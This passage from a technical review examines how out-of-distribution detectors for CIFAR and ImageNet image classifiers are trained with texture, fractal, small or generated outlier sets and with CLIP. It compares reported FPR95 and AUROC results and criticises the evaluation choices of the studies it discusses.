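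Most of the improvement comes from the head term. Seifi and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with different parts of the objective and measured average FPR95. Without any outlier term it was 14.46%, almost the same as the 14.49% before fine-tuning, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Adding the head term lowered it to 12.45%, and adding the encoder term lowered it further to 12.01%. The encoder term's small effect is expected, because with ten classes the factors α and 1/K together multiply it by 0.01, while the head term has a weight of 1.

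### Results by test set

In their main experiments, Seifi and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs and then fine-tuned it for 50 epochs with DTD as the outlier set. They call the result OPSupCon-R. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model with the energy loss.

The table gives FPR95 with ID images as positives, so each figure is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts. LSUN-C and LSUN-R are cropped and resized versions of the LSUN scene photographs, iSUN is another set of scenes, and iNaturalist contains images of plants and animals. Seifi and colleagues don't report the last row, which is calculated from their figures for the separate test sets.

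| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, no outliers | CIFAR-10, DTD with contrastive loss | CIFAR-10, DTD with energy loss | CIFAR-100, no outliers | CIFAR-100, DTD with contrastive loss | CIFAR-100, DTD with energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 14.09% | 4.95% | 2.71% | 66.14% | 51.22% | 27.65% |
| SVHN | 3.16% | 0.85% | 1.92% | 47.74% | 44.26% | 29.13% |
| Places365 | 26.96% | 21.17% | 36.85% | 76.89% | 74.52% | 75.86% |
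| LSUN-C | 3.74% | 1.33% | 64.98% | 27.64% | 20.38% | 52.26% |
| LSUN-R | 6.43% | 9.52% | 4.40% | 47.64% | 38.54% | 13.46% |
| iSUN | 6.29% | 7.71% | 2.48% | 55.10% | 46.45% | 14.38% |
| iNaturalist | 10.70% | 9.87% | 7.53% | 43.67% | 47.71% | 70.28% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 41.03% | 36.04% | 51.07% | 83.45% | 84.74% | 89.84% |
| MNIST | 1.62% | 2.79% | 45.78% | 33.93% | 33.89% | 96.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30.95% | 25.83% | 31.80% | 72.15% | 68.00% | 62.50% |
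| Average of all ten | 14.49% | 12.01% | 24.95% | 55.43% | 50.97% | 53.16% |
| Average without DTD | 14.54% | 12.79% | 27.42% | 54.25% | 50.94% | 56.00% |

The paper's main table gives 36.42% for the CIFAR-10 detector tested on CIFAR-100, but this should be 36.04%, the figure in its supplement, because only that figure fits the reported average of 12.01%.

With the contrastive loss, textures do help the detector recognise other kinds of image. On the nine test sets that supplied no outliers, average FPR95 fell by 1.8 points for CIFAR-10 and by 3.3 points for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 detector improved on six of the nine. Its FPR95 fell by about five points each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are near-OOD and contain objects, so learning to reject textures seems to help with some unfamiliar objects. It did slightly worse on MNIST, iSUN and LSUN-R. The LSUN-R result may matter little,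 because Zhang and colleagues exclude that dataset from their benchmark for containing images with obvious artefacts.

The near-OOD gain disappeared when CIFAR-100 was the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 the test set. Adding the textures raised FPR95 from 83.45% to 84.74% and lowered AUROC from 73.12% to 71.01%. An ordinary cross-entropy classifier had an AUROC of 79.16% on the same pair, so contrastive training alone had already made the detector worse. Even 80 Million Tiny Images hardly helped on this pair.

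The texture outliers account for only about a quarter of the improvement over ordinary training on each dataset. A cross-entropy classifier trained without outliers had an average FPR95 of 23.02% on CIFAR-10 and 69.67% on CIFAR-100. Contrastive training and prototypes alone lowered these figures to 14.49% and 55.43%, about three quarters of the total improvement.

The choice of score matters almost as much as the textures. When Seifi and colleagues evaluated the DTD-trained CIFAR-10 model with the MSP instead of the largest logit, average FPR95 was 14.09%, close to the base model's average with the largest logit. With the energy score it was 13.05%. No score was best on every dataset. The MSP had a lower FPR95 than the largest logit on CIFAR-100 (33.88% versus 36.04%) but a much higher one on MNIST (13.20% versus 2.79%).

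### A larger network

Seifi and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a deeper network, and fine-tuned it on DTD for 25 epochs. Results improved slightly on CIFAR-10, from 12.90% to 11.35%, and much more on CIFAR-100, from 71.18% to 45.21%. Excluding the DTD test set made the CIFAR-100 improvement slightly larger.

Much of this second improvement came from a poor starting point. Before training on outliers, the large CIFAR-100 model accepted 99.81% of MNIST digits as ordinary images, and its AUROC on them was 44.98%, worse than chance. After training on textures, it accepted 8.58%. MNIST alone accounted for about nine of the 26 points. FPR95 also fell by 51 points on LSUN-R and 45 on iSUN, but on CIFAR-10 it rose again, from 86.64% to 87.34%. Textures helped the larger network more than the smaller one on digits and scenes, but not on CIFAR-10, the test set with the most similar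 objects.

### The same textures with an energy loss

The energy results show that good outliers alone do not guarantee better detection. Energy fine-tuning with the same textures raised the contrastive CIFAR-10 model's average FPR95 from 14.49% to 24.95%. The model became very good at detecting textures, with an FPR95 of 2.71% on DTD, but much worse at detecting several other kinds of outlier image.

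On CIFAR-100, the energy loss raises average FPR95 from 54.25% to 56.00% on the nine test sets other than DTD. The ten-set average still falls, from 55.43% to 53.16%, because it includes DTD, the source of the outliers. Testing on the source of the outliers can therefore make a harmful change look useful.

Results on the two LSUN test sets suggest a cause for the failure. Both sets show the same kinds of scene, but one was made by cropping photographs and the other by resizing them. A detector that used the content of a scene should therefore perform similarly on both. For the CIFAR-10 model, however, energy fine-tuning raised FPR95 from 3.74% to 64.98% on the cropped scenes and lowered it from 6.43% to 4.40% on the resized ones. For the CIFAR-100 model, it raised FPR95 by 25 points on the cropped scenes and lowered it by 34 points on the resized ones.

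The network may have learned to flag dense fine detail, which is common both in textures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and in badly resized photographs. MNIST images, which are mostly plain background, would then score as in-distribution, and FPR95 on MNIST rose by 44 points for CIFAR-10 and by 62 for CIFAR-100. SVHN doesn't fit this explanation well, because its house numbers are also fairly smooth, yet detection of them improved in both cases. Seifi and colleagues conclude only that energy fine-tuning is unreliable on top of their base model.

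The energy loss did work with textures on an ordinary cross-entropy classifier. Fine-tuning lowered average FPR95 from 23.02% to 16.63% for CIFAR-10 and from 69.67% to 62.95% for CIFAR-100. With the DTD test set excluded, the average still fell by 5.2 and 5.7 points. These reductions are larger than those from the contrastive loss, though the cross-entropy models started with a much higher FPR95.

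The energy loss also helped with the larger contrastive model, ResNet-50, lowering the average from 12.90% to 11.63% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.18% to 65.12% on CIFAR-100. The evidence for textures is stronger because it comes from two different losses, but whether a given loss helps depends on the network and how it was first trained.

### Textures against Tiny ImageNet

In their supplement, Seifi and colleagues made a comparison missing from the results above, between textures and photographs of objects. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with DTD or Tiny ImageNet as the outlier set, using the same contrastive loss, and tested both versions on six OOD datasets. These figures are a little worse than the earlier ones, probably because they trained the models for 100 epochs instead of 500 and fine-tuned them for 10 instead of 50.

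| OOD test set | FPR95, no outliers | FPR95, DTD | FPR95, Tiny ImageNet | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, DTD | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 20.44% | 8.27% | 19.81% | 96.04% | 98.48% | 96.66% |
| SVHN | 5.32% | 3.27% | 2.53% | 98.99% | 99.26% | 99.43% |
| Places365 | 26.38% | 21.98% | 25.82% | 94.85% | 95.37% | 95.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.62% | 43.70% | 47.19% | 90.47% | 91.20% | 91.14% |
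| MNIST | 5.34% | 6.46% | 1.93% | 98.81% | 98.58% | 99.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 35.60% | 33.12% | 33.53% | 92.92% | 93.40% | 94.03% |
| Average of all six | 23.45% | 19.46% | 21.80% | 95.34% | 96.04% | 95.98% |
| Average of the four neutral sets | 21.17% | 18.85% | 19.37% | 95.78% | 96.10% | 96.31% |

Seifi and colleagues conclude from averages over six test sets that DTD is the better outlier set, and they attribute this to DTD being generic and free of specific objects. But each average includes results on the dataset that supplied the outliers, and the DTD test set alone accounts for 1.92 points of the 2.34-point overall difference in FPR95. They also don't describe a split between training and test textures, so the DTD-trained model may have been tested on photographs used in its training.

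The last row, which is calculated from the paper's figures and not reported there, gives a fairer comparison because it covers only the four test sets that neither version used for training. DTD leads by half a point on FPR95, and Tiny ImageNet leads by a fifth of a point on AUROC. By FPR95, DTD is better on the scenes in Places365 and the objects in CIFAR-100, while Tiny ImageNet is better on the house numbers in SVHN and the handwritten digits in MNIST.

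Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Seifi and colleagues don't report how much their results vary across repeated training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times for each method in their benchmark, also for 100 epochs. The standard deviation of far-OOD AUROC was 0.43 points for a plain classifier and 0.13 points for OE. A difference of 0.21 points between two outlier sets is about the same size.

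A tie would still be a good result for textures, because DTD is small and does not need to be filtered to remove CIFAR-10 classes. The Tiny ImageNet result is especially encouraging because the detector trained on textures accepted 33.12% of Tiny ImageNet images, slightly fewer than the 33.53% accepted by the detector trained on Tiny ImageNet itself, although the detector trained on Tiny ImageNet had the higher AUROC.

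Tiny ImageNet may not have been a strong baseline, however. It covers only 200 categories, and some of its images show CIFAR-10 classes. Seifi and colleagues don't mention removing these images before training. If the images were left in, the overlap could explain why Tiny ImageNet helped so little even on its own test set.

The comparison also omits 300K Random Images, the outlier set that most CIFAR experiments use, and covers only one ID dataset. No CIFAR-100 run uses Tiny ImageNet as the outlier set, so the CIFAR-100 results show that textures are better than no outlier set, but not how they compare with photographs.

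### The outlier exposure baseline

The paper includes a large outlier set only indirectly, through the OE result in a table that compares the new method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. OE has an average FPR95 of 83.90%, against 19.46% for the contrastive method with textures. This gap may overstate the advantage of textures, because in the same table OE also does worse than the MSP baseline, which uses no outliers and has an average FPR95 of 58.44%. In the original experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, OE greatly improved on that baseline.

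Seifi and colleagues took the results for this OE model from the first version of OpenOOD rather than training it themselves. The two near-OOD AUROCs in their table average 76.4%, the same as in OpenOOD. For that model, Yang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the outlier set without removing the CIFAR classes. The comparison is therefore between one method trained with textures and another trained with photographs that include CIFAR classes, so it can't show which outliers are better.

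Seifi and colleagues report a 22.81-point improvement over the state of the art on CIFAR-10, but LogitNorm, which uses no outliers, is only 6.45 points behind in their table, with an average FPR95 of 25.91%. Their own base model, also without outliers, reaches 23.45%. On CIFAR-100, the contrastive method with textures averages 61.90%, while SSD, a contrastive method that uses no outliers, averages 62.17%.

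Zhang and colleagues' later benchmark allows a better, though still rough, comparison. It uses the same six OOD datasets as this table and also trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. Its OE model trains on ImageNet photographs with the CIFAR classes removed. The averages below for the texture-trained model are calculated from Seifi and colleagues' figures.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD AUROC | CIFAR-10, far-OOD AUROC | CIFAR-100, near-OOD AUROC | CIFAR-100, far-OOD AUROC |
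|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier with MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| OE with cleaned photographs | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% |
| Contrastive loss with DTD | 92.3% | 97.9% | 75.8% | 88.0% |

For both ID datasets, the model trained with photographs as outliers does better on near-OOD data, and the model trained with textures does better on far-OOD data. Without DTD, the texture-trained model's far-OOD average falls only to 97.7% for CIFAR-10 and 87.0% for CIFAR-100, so its lead doesn't depend on testing with textures. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, the texture-trained model is worse than a plain classifier. The photograph-trained model's lead on that measure is probably inflated, because Tiny ImageNet, one of the two test sets, comes from the same source as the OE outliers.

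The two detectors also differ in their loss, data augmentation and starting point, so the table gives only limited evidence about the effect of the outliers alone. Seifi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model already had a near-OOD AUROC of 91.7% and a far-OOD AUROC of 97.2% before it was trained on textures, and DTD added less than a point to each. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, photographs added 6.8 and 5.3 points to a weaker model. Training the same model with the same loss on each outlier set would allow a direct comparison, but Seifi and colleagues did not do this.

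### Textures made by a generator

Seifi and colleagues say twice that textures like those in DTD could be generated synthetically, but they never trained on a generated set. Generated textures would remove the need to collect photographs and allow the method to use more than DTD's 5,640 images.

Later work makes the first half of the claim credible. *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* (2024) introduces the Prompted Textures Dataset, which contains 246,285 images in 56 texture classes, more than 40 times as many images as DTD. Its makers wrote descriptive prompts for text-to-image models. They had to adapt the usual procedure to textures, so producing such a dataset takes more than prompting a model with the names of DTD's categories.

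The same work is also relevant to the worry about leopards and tigers. The dataset can be used to measure texture bias, the tendency of a classifier to identify objects by their surfaces. The measure, called the Texture Object Association Value, shows which textures a classifier associates with which objects. Users could apply it in advance to find textures likely to conflict with the ID classes and leave them out of the outlier set. No one seems to have tested this.

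Searches of arXiv found no replication of the DTD result. Apart from the experiments with noise, they also found no study that trains a detector on dead leaves, fractals or similar computer-generated pictures as complete outlier images. Unless such a study exists elsewhere, the claim that generated textures would work as well as photographed ones has not been tested directly.

### Fractals mixed into training images

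The closest available evidence comes from *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which blends artificial pictures into the ID training images instead of using them as outliers. Each training image goes through up to four rounds of mixing. Each round combines the image, by addition or multiplication, with either an altered copy of itself or a picture from a separate mixing set. The result keeps its original label, so a bird overlaid with a fractal is still labelled a bird. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy with no outlier term.

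PixMix's standard mixing set has 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images optimised to strongly activate particular units of a network. PixMix raised average AUROC from 91.9% to 97.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-100, while OE reached 98.4% and 90.3%. PixMix therefore came within 1.5 points of OE on both datasets, using fewer than 20,000 artificial images and no example outliers.

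Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues found this surprising, since one might expect that training a network to classify strange-looking mixtures would make strange images seem more familiar. The seven test sets include DTD, computer-made blobs and two kinds of noise, but not the other CIFAR dataset, so the averages provide little evidence about near-OOD data.

They also replaced the mixing set with other images and retrained on CIFAR-100. This is the only experiment here that compares several types of procedural image with real photographs.

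| Mixing set | Average AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 77.7% |
| Dead leaves (overlapping squares) | 81.8% |
| FractalDB (black-and-white fractals from formulas) | 82.5% |
| Pictures from StyleGAN, a generator network | 83.7% |
| Random patterns with the statistics of natural images | 85.8% |
| 300K Random Images | 86.2% |
| Feature visualisations | 88.1% |
| Colour fractals from an art website | 88.9% |
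| Colour fractals and feature visualisations | 89.3% |

Every kind of picture did better than ordinary training. The four synthetic datasets from earlier research all did worse than real photographs, though the best came within half a point. Fractals that people designed and selected for their appearance did better than photographs, while fractals that a program produced from formulas did much worse. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that structural complexity, meaning organised detail rather than randomness, is important. But the better fractals also have colour and more variety, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

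This ranking may not carry over to OE. In PixMix, the network has to recognise the bird despite the fractal mixed into the image. With OE, it would have to reject an image that is entirely fractal, and a simple cue such as the absence of colour might be enough. FractalDB's black-and-white pictures could therefore be even worse as an outlier set than as a mixing set.

The more successful fractals aren't as easy to produce as they look, either. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues downloaded them from DeviantArt, a website where artists publish their work, because generating equally diverse fractals would have been a substantial research project. *MoireDB* (2025) points out that copyright protects some of them, which makes commercial use of PixMix questionable. A company that used these fractals to avoid ImageNet's legal problems would face a similar problem on a smaller scale.

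PixMix has a mixed record in independent benchmarks. In the first version of OpenOOD, it had the best near-OOD AUROC of any method on CIFAR-10, 93.1% against 86.9% for the MSP baseline. On CIFAR-100, it raised far-OOD AUROC from 77.6% to 85.5% but slightly lowered near-OOD AUROC, from 80.1% to 79.6%. Training on textures with the contrastive loss is similarly weak on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100.

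The benefit is smaller still on ImageNet. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues reported that PixMix raised AUROC from 79.7% to 85.7% on their seven test sets. Zhang and colleagues tested it on photographs of unfamiliar objects, plants, animals and textures. With the MSP as the score, they found that PixMix raised AUROC by 0.8 points on near-OOD data and 0.4 points on far-OOD data. With ASH, their strongest score for ImageNet, it lowered far-OOD AUROC from 95.7% to 92.2%.

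## A handful of outlier images in place of thousands

DTD replaces hundreds of thousands of outliers with a few thousand. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained detectors with only a few hundred random photographs, a few dozen, or just one. Some of these detectors worked very well, but on a different task from the one in the previous sections, which limits how far the results apply.

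### One normal class and no labels

The task is anomaly detection, where the training data are a single group of normal images without class labels. Researchers usually test it with a one-vs-rest benchmark. They choose one class of a labelled dataset as normal, such as the airplanes in CIFAR-10, and train the detector on that class plus any outliers. The detector must then separate new airplanes from images of the other nine classes. Researchers repeat this with each class as normal and average the AUROCs.

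An OOD detector for CIFAR-10 has to accept all ten classes, but it can learn from their labels. An anomaly detector has no classes to predict, so OE's uniform-distribution term doesn't apply to it, but its normal images are much less varied. Pooling all the ID classes into one normal group turns an anomaly detector into an OOD detector, but Liznerski and colleagues note that this usually works less well than methods that use the labels.

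The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, after all CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images were removed. Those for ImageNet-30, a benchmark of 30 ImageNet classes, came from ImageNet-22K without the 1,000 competition classes. Tiny Images probably still contained other pictures of cats and trucks, so a random outlier could occasionally show the same kind of object as a test anomaly.

### Binary and hypersphere classification

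The simplest detector is a binary classifier. A network turns an image x into a feature vector φ(x), and a final linear layer with a sigmoid converts φ(x) into the probability that the image is normal. Training minimises binary cross-entropy (BCE). The boundary is flat in feature space, so the classifier treats every image on one side as normal, however far that image lies from the training images. One would therefore expect a classifier trained with few outliers to mistake many unfamiliar images for normal ones.

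Hypersphere classification (HSC) replaces the linear layer and sigmoid with exp(−‖φ(x)‖²), which equals 1 at the origin and falls in every direction. With y = 1 for normal images and y = 0 for outliers, the loss is the average over all training images of

y‖φ(x)‖² − (1 − y) log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)).

The squared length ‖φ(x)‖² is also the outlier score. An outlier with a squared length of 0.1 adds 2.35 to the sum, while one with a squared length of 3 adds only 0.05. Training therefore pushes outliers away from the origin until moving them further barely reduces the sum, and it keeps pulling normal images inwards. The normal region is a ball, so an unfamiliar image counts as normal only if the network happens to map it close to the origin. Liznerski and colleagues replaced the squared length with √(‖φ(x)‖² + 1) − 1, which grows more slowly for distant points and gave better results in their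 experiments.

Without outliers, the squared-length version of the loss reduces to Deep SVDD, an earlier method, with its centre at the origin. The table compares it with detectors trained with the full outlier sets. CSI, the previous best method on ImageNet-30, uses no outliers and learns from transformed copies of the normal images.

| Method | Outliers | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on ImageNet-30 |
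|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | None | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| CSI | None | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| HSC | Full set | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| BCE | Full set | 96.1% | 97.7% |

The plain classifier did slightly better than HSC on both benchmarks. This was unexpected because researchers had generally assumed that no collection of outliers could represent everything abnormal, and that a detector therefore needed a compact normal region.

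### How many random images are enough

Liznerski and colleagues then varied the number of random outliers, starting from one and doubling it each time. Every training batch contained 128 normal images and 128 outliers, so a small outlier set appeared repeatedly, with random changes in cropping, orientation, colour and noise.

HSC outperformed BCE with very few outliers. BCE overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10, and at about 32 on ImageNet-30 and on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. With about 256 random photographs, BCE also outperformed CSI on ImageNet-30.

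A set of 256 images is small enough that one person could check it in about 21 minutes, at five seconds an image. Liznerski and colleagues point out that outliers may bias a detector towards flagging certain things as abnormal, and that developers can control what a small set contains.

CSI used no outliers in training, so beating its 91.6% with 256 outlier images is less demanding than it sounds. It also doesn't mean that they match the full collection, which gave 97.7%.

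Results differed on small greyscale images. On handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), HSC did about as well with one outlier as with many, while BCE needed many. Deep SVDD already reached 97.6% on MNIST without outliers, so adding them could improve the result only slightly. Random photographs also helped little when the normal images were textures or factory products.

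### The best and worst single image

To find out how much one outlier can help or harm, Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single images with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 64 random images from the outlier collection. For each image, it trains a detector on the normal class with that image as the only outlier, and records the test AUROC. It then runs tournaments in which the best of three images survives, and replaces some survivors with images that have similar pixel values. The search runs for 50 rounds, so each normal class requires over 3,000 evaluations, with two training runs per evaluation.

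ImageNet-10 below means the first ten classes of ImageNet-30, each of which served as the normal class against all the others.

| Single outlier | CIFAR-10, HSC | CIFAR-10, BCE | ImageNet-10, HSC | ImageNet-10, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 77.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Worst found | 43.3% | 31.6% | 39.2% | 26.3% |

The best single image made HSC about as accurate as 32 random ones did. An AUROC of 79.3% is much higher than Deep SVDD's but still far below that of CSI, which needs no outliers.

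Nobody could choose this image in practice, because the search scored each candidate on the test anomalies. The best figures therefore show what one image can achieve when it is selected using the test data. They aren't strict upper limits, since a purely random search found images that raised BCE's average on ImageNet-10 to 77.8%, two points above the evolutionary search.

The worst images made BCE much worse than guessing. Colour could explain this. If the normal class is airplanes, mostly photographed against the sky, and the only outlier is an even bluer picture, a classifier can separate the two by treating blue as abnormal. Frogs and trucks, which are less blue than airplanes, will then seem more normal than airplanes. HSC is less vulnerable, probably because its loss pulls the normal images together whatever the outlier looks like. For airliners, the worst outlier reduced BCE to 15.7%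 but HSC only to 41.3%.

Liznerski and colleagues noticed that images with colour patterns similar to those of the normal images appeared more often among the worst outliers than among the best. This seems to conflict with *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where generated near-OOD images were more useful as outliers than either CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The number of outliers may explain the difference. A detector can easily learn a misleading rule from one image, but a large set of similar-looking outliers differs from the ID images in so many ways that no single colour rule will separate them.

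Liznerski and colleagues found more evidence that colour matters when they repeated the search with filtered images. In one version, they blurred all the training and test images so heavily that a 32 × 32 picture kept only 16 of its 1,024 frequency components. This leaves little more than a rough arrangement of colours, yet HSC's best result on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 77.5%. When they removed the coarse structure and kept the edges, HSC's best result fell to 68.8%. On ImageNet-10 the difference was smaller for HSC, and BCE did better with edges.

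A single outlier can therefore help a CIFAR-10 detector without teaching it much about objects. Colour may be enough to separate many frogs from airplanes, but it's unreliable for distinguishing an unfamiliar animal from ID data that include many animals.

### More varied normal images

Liznerski and colleagues also reversed the benchmark, treating nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the remaining one as anomalous. This leave-one-class-out task is closer to OOD detection, although the detector still has no class labels. Detectors needed more outliers to work well on it, and they scored lower even with the full collection. BCE reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10 and 88.2% on ImageNet-30, compared with 96.1% and 97.7% on the one-vs-rest task.

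More varied normal data would leave fewer simple features that separate normal images from outliers. But the size comparison isn't completely fair, because in the leave-one-class-out experiments with small outlier sets, the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 30 epochs without random alterations to the images, while the one-vs-rest networks trained for 200 epochs with them. These alterations probably matter most when the outlier set is tiny, so the training procedure may explain part of why more outliers were needed.

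The variety of the outliers mattered less than one might expect. For the one-vs-rest task on CIFAR-10, Liznerski and colleagues used randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. Detection improved as they added classes, but one class was enough for a good result. For example, a network trained to distinguish automobiles from beavers was a competitive automobile detector, even though the test contained no beavers. BCE also outperformed HSC with one class, although it had trailed HSC with only a few random images. Each extra class also added images, as in the similar experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues.

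### Fewer outliers for a multi-class classifier

The evidence closest to the standard OOD task comes from Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*. They fine-tuned CIFAR classifiers with 50,000, 5,000 or 1,000 outliers from Tiny ImageNet. The table compares their results for ordinary OE with the MSP baseline. FPR95 appears to count ID images as positives.

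| Number of outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.21% | 90.61% | 79.71% | 76.13% |
| 1,000 | 16.74% | 97.11% | 38.40% | 88.93% |
| 5,000 | 15.16% | 97.31% | 33.64% | 89.98% |
| 50,000 | 12.64% | 97.76% | 26.72% | 91.12% |

More outliers helped at every step, but the first thousand gave about 90% of the full reduction in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 and 78% on CIFAR-100. The larger shortfall on CIFAR-100 fits the leave-one-class-out results, where more varied normal data required more outliers. Small outlier sets didn't harm classification. CIFAR-100 accuracy was 76.14% with 1,000 outliers and 75.58% with 50,000.

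These averages may make small outlier sets look better than they are. Three of the five test sets (iSUN, LSUN-R and LSUN-C) are scene collections that OE with the full outlier set detects almost perfectly. In Zhu and colleagues' separate results for CIFAR-100, these three sets account for 87% of the total fall in FPR95. On Places365, which also contains scenes, FPR95 fell only from 82.31% to 77.42%.

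This contrast between scene datasets suggests that the detector is partly responding to how the images were processed. Tiny ImageNet images need to be resized or cropped for a CIFAR network, and resizing could leave artefacts like those in LSUN-R. A thousand examples would be plenty for learning such a cue. The test sets also don't include the other CIFAR dataset, so they provide little evidence about near-OOD detection with few outliers.

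Zhu and colleagues' own method, DivOE, is designed to make a limited outlier set more useful. It changes the pixels of half the outliers in each batch in five small steps so that the network's output moves further from uniform, then trains the network to give a uniform output on the altered images. This resembles ACET's treatment of noise but starts from photographs. With 1,000 outliers, DivOE lowered FPR95 from 16.74% to 15.38% on CIFAR-10, close to what ordinary OE achieved with 5,000. On CIFAR-100 it lowered FPR95 from 38.40% to 36.74%, a much smaller improvement than that from adding 4,000 real images.

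### When the outliers come from the classes in the test

Very small outlier sets can work very well if they show the same classes as the test outliers. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled image collection. They gave its classifier extra outputs for the OOD classes and trained it with one to ten examples of each. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, AUROC reached 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier scored below 76% on the same pair, even when trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.

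The method uses at most 100 outlier images, up to ten from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. However, the detector is trained on the same classes of outlier it is tested on, so the result isn't evidence that it would detect other kinds. The result also depends on the pre-trained network. Fort and colleagues suggest that this network already places images of the same class close together, so a few examples are enough to mark out each outlier class.

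Recent work on scarce outliers often assumes that developers have a few real examples of what they want to detect. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines known anomalies with synthetic ones. The synthetic examples improve the model in regions where data are sparse, and the paper proves a convergence guarantee for neural networks trained this way.

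In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) apply a loss much like HSC's to text. They compute a squared distance d² between a text and the ID data, and treat exp(−d²) as the probability that the text is ID. The method can use any number of outliers, including none. They designed it for cases where a large, varied outlier set is hard to obtain, such as translation from a less widely spoken language. Without outliers, its average FPR95 on a news summarisation task was 4.67%, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method.

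The number of outliers at which a plain classifier becomes the better choice seems to depend heavily on the data. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) finds that the best strategy depends largely on the total number of anomaly examples. It was better to move straight to a supervised classifier when there were fewer input features, but semi-supervised methods beat supervised ones in every case tested with more features. This is roughly the reverse of Liznerski and colleagues' finding that the plain classifier overtook HSC with few outliers on photographs but needed many on simpler greyscale images. Their thresholds of 8 and 32 images are therefore unlikely to apply generally.

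### A detector with no outlier set

Liznerski and colleagues also tested a detector that needed no training images from the benchmark, either normal or anomalous. They used CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors and gives matching pairs a high similarity. For airplanes, the detector compares a test image with the phrases "a photo of a airplane" and "a photo of something". If the two similarities are a and b, the outlier score is

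exp(100b) / (exp(100a) + exp(100b)).

With a = 0.25 and b = 0.22, the score is about 0.05, and swapping the values raises it to about 0.95. The detector needs the name of the normal class but not the names of the anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues call this zero-shot detection. They also fine-tuned CLIP on normal images and outliers using a binary cross-entropy loss.

| One-vs-rest benchmark | Best network trained from scratch with outliers | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers |
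|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet-30 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| DTD (textures) | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.7% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

For common objects and birds, these results weaken the case for using any outlier set. CLIP, given the name of the normal class, is a better detector than a network trained from scratch with a huge collection of photographs. Adding outliers to CLIP barely improves detection on ImageNet-30 and adds only 0.4 points on CUB.

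Outliers still help when the normal data are more varied or less like CLIP's training images. On the leave-one-class-out version of CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with outliers raised CLIP's AUROC from 92.2% to 98.4%. On handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP was only slightly better than chance, while a small network trained with handwritten letters as outliers was almost perfect. Liznerski and colleagues add that some developers can't use a large pre-trained model because their hardware is too limited or a publicly available network would be a security risk.

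It's also debatable whether CLIP works without outliers. Its 400 million training images almost certainly include many airplanes, frogs and trucks, so it was probably trained on every kind of anomaly in the CIFAR-10 test. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern themselves and call the growing use of pre-trained models somewhat problematic. They are somewhat reassured that when CLIP's creators removed training data that overlapped with the test datasets, performance dropped only insignificantly on average.

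Removing the overlapping images would address only part of the objection, because many other photographs of frogs and trucks would remain. A fairer test would use kinds of anomalies missing from the pre-training data, but these are hard to find when the collection is so large. CLIP also doesn't avoid the work of collecting and checking images from the web. Its training collection is five times the size of 80 Million Tiny Images, and anyone who uses the model depends on the choices made in assembling it.

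## Images from generative models in place of real outliers

Image generators offer another way to avoid collecting outliers. A trained generator can produce any number of images, and its user can steer them towards the edge of the ID data, where they may be most useful for training a detector. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, presents generation as a scalable way to address a basic weakness of OE, that suitable OOD training data may not be available. Unlike noise or fractals, generated images can look like photographs of objects.

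### A GAN trained alongside the classifier

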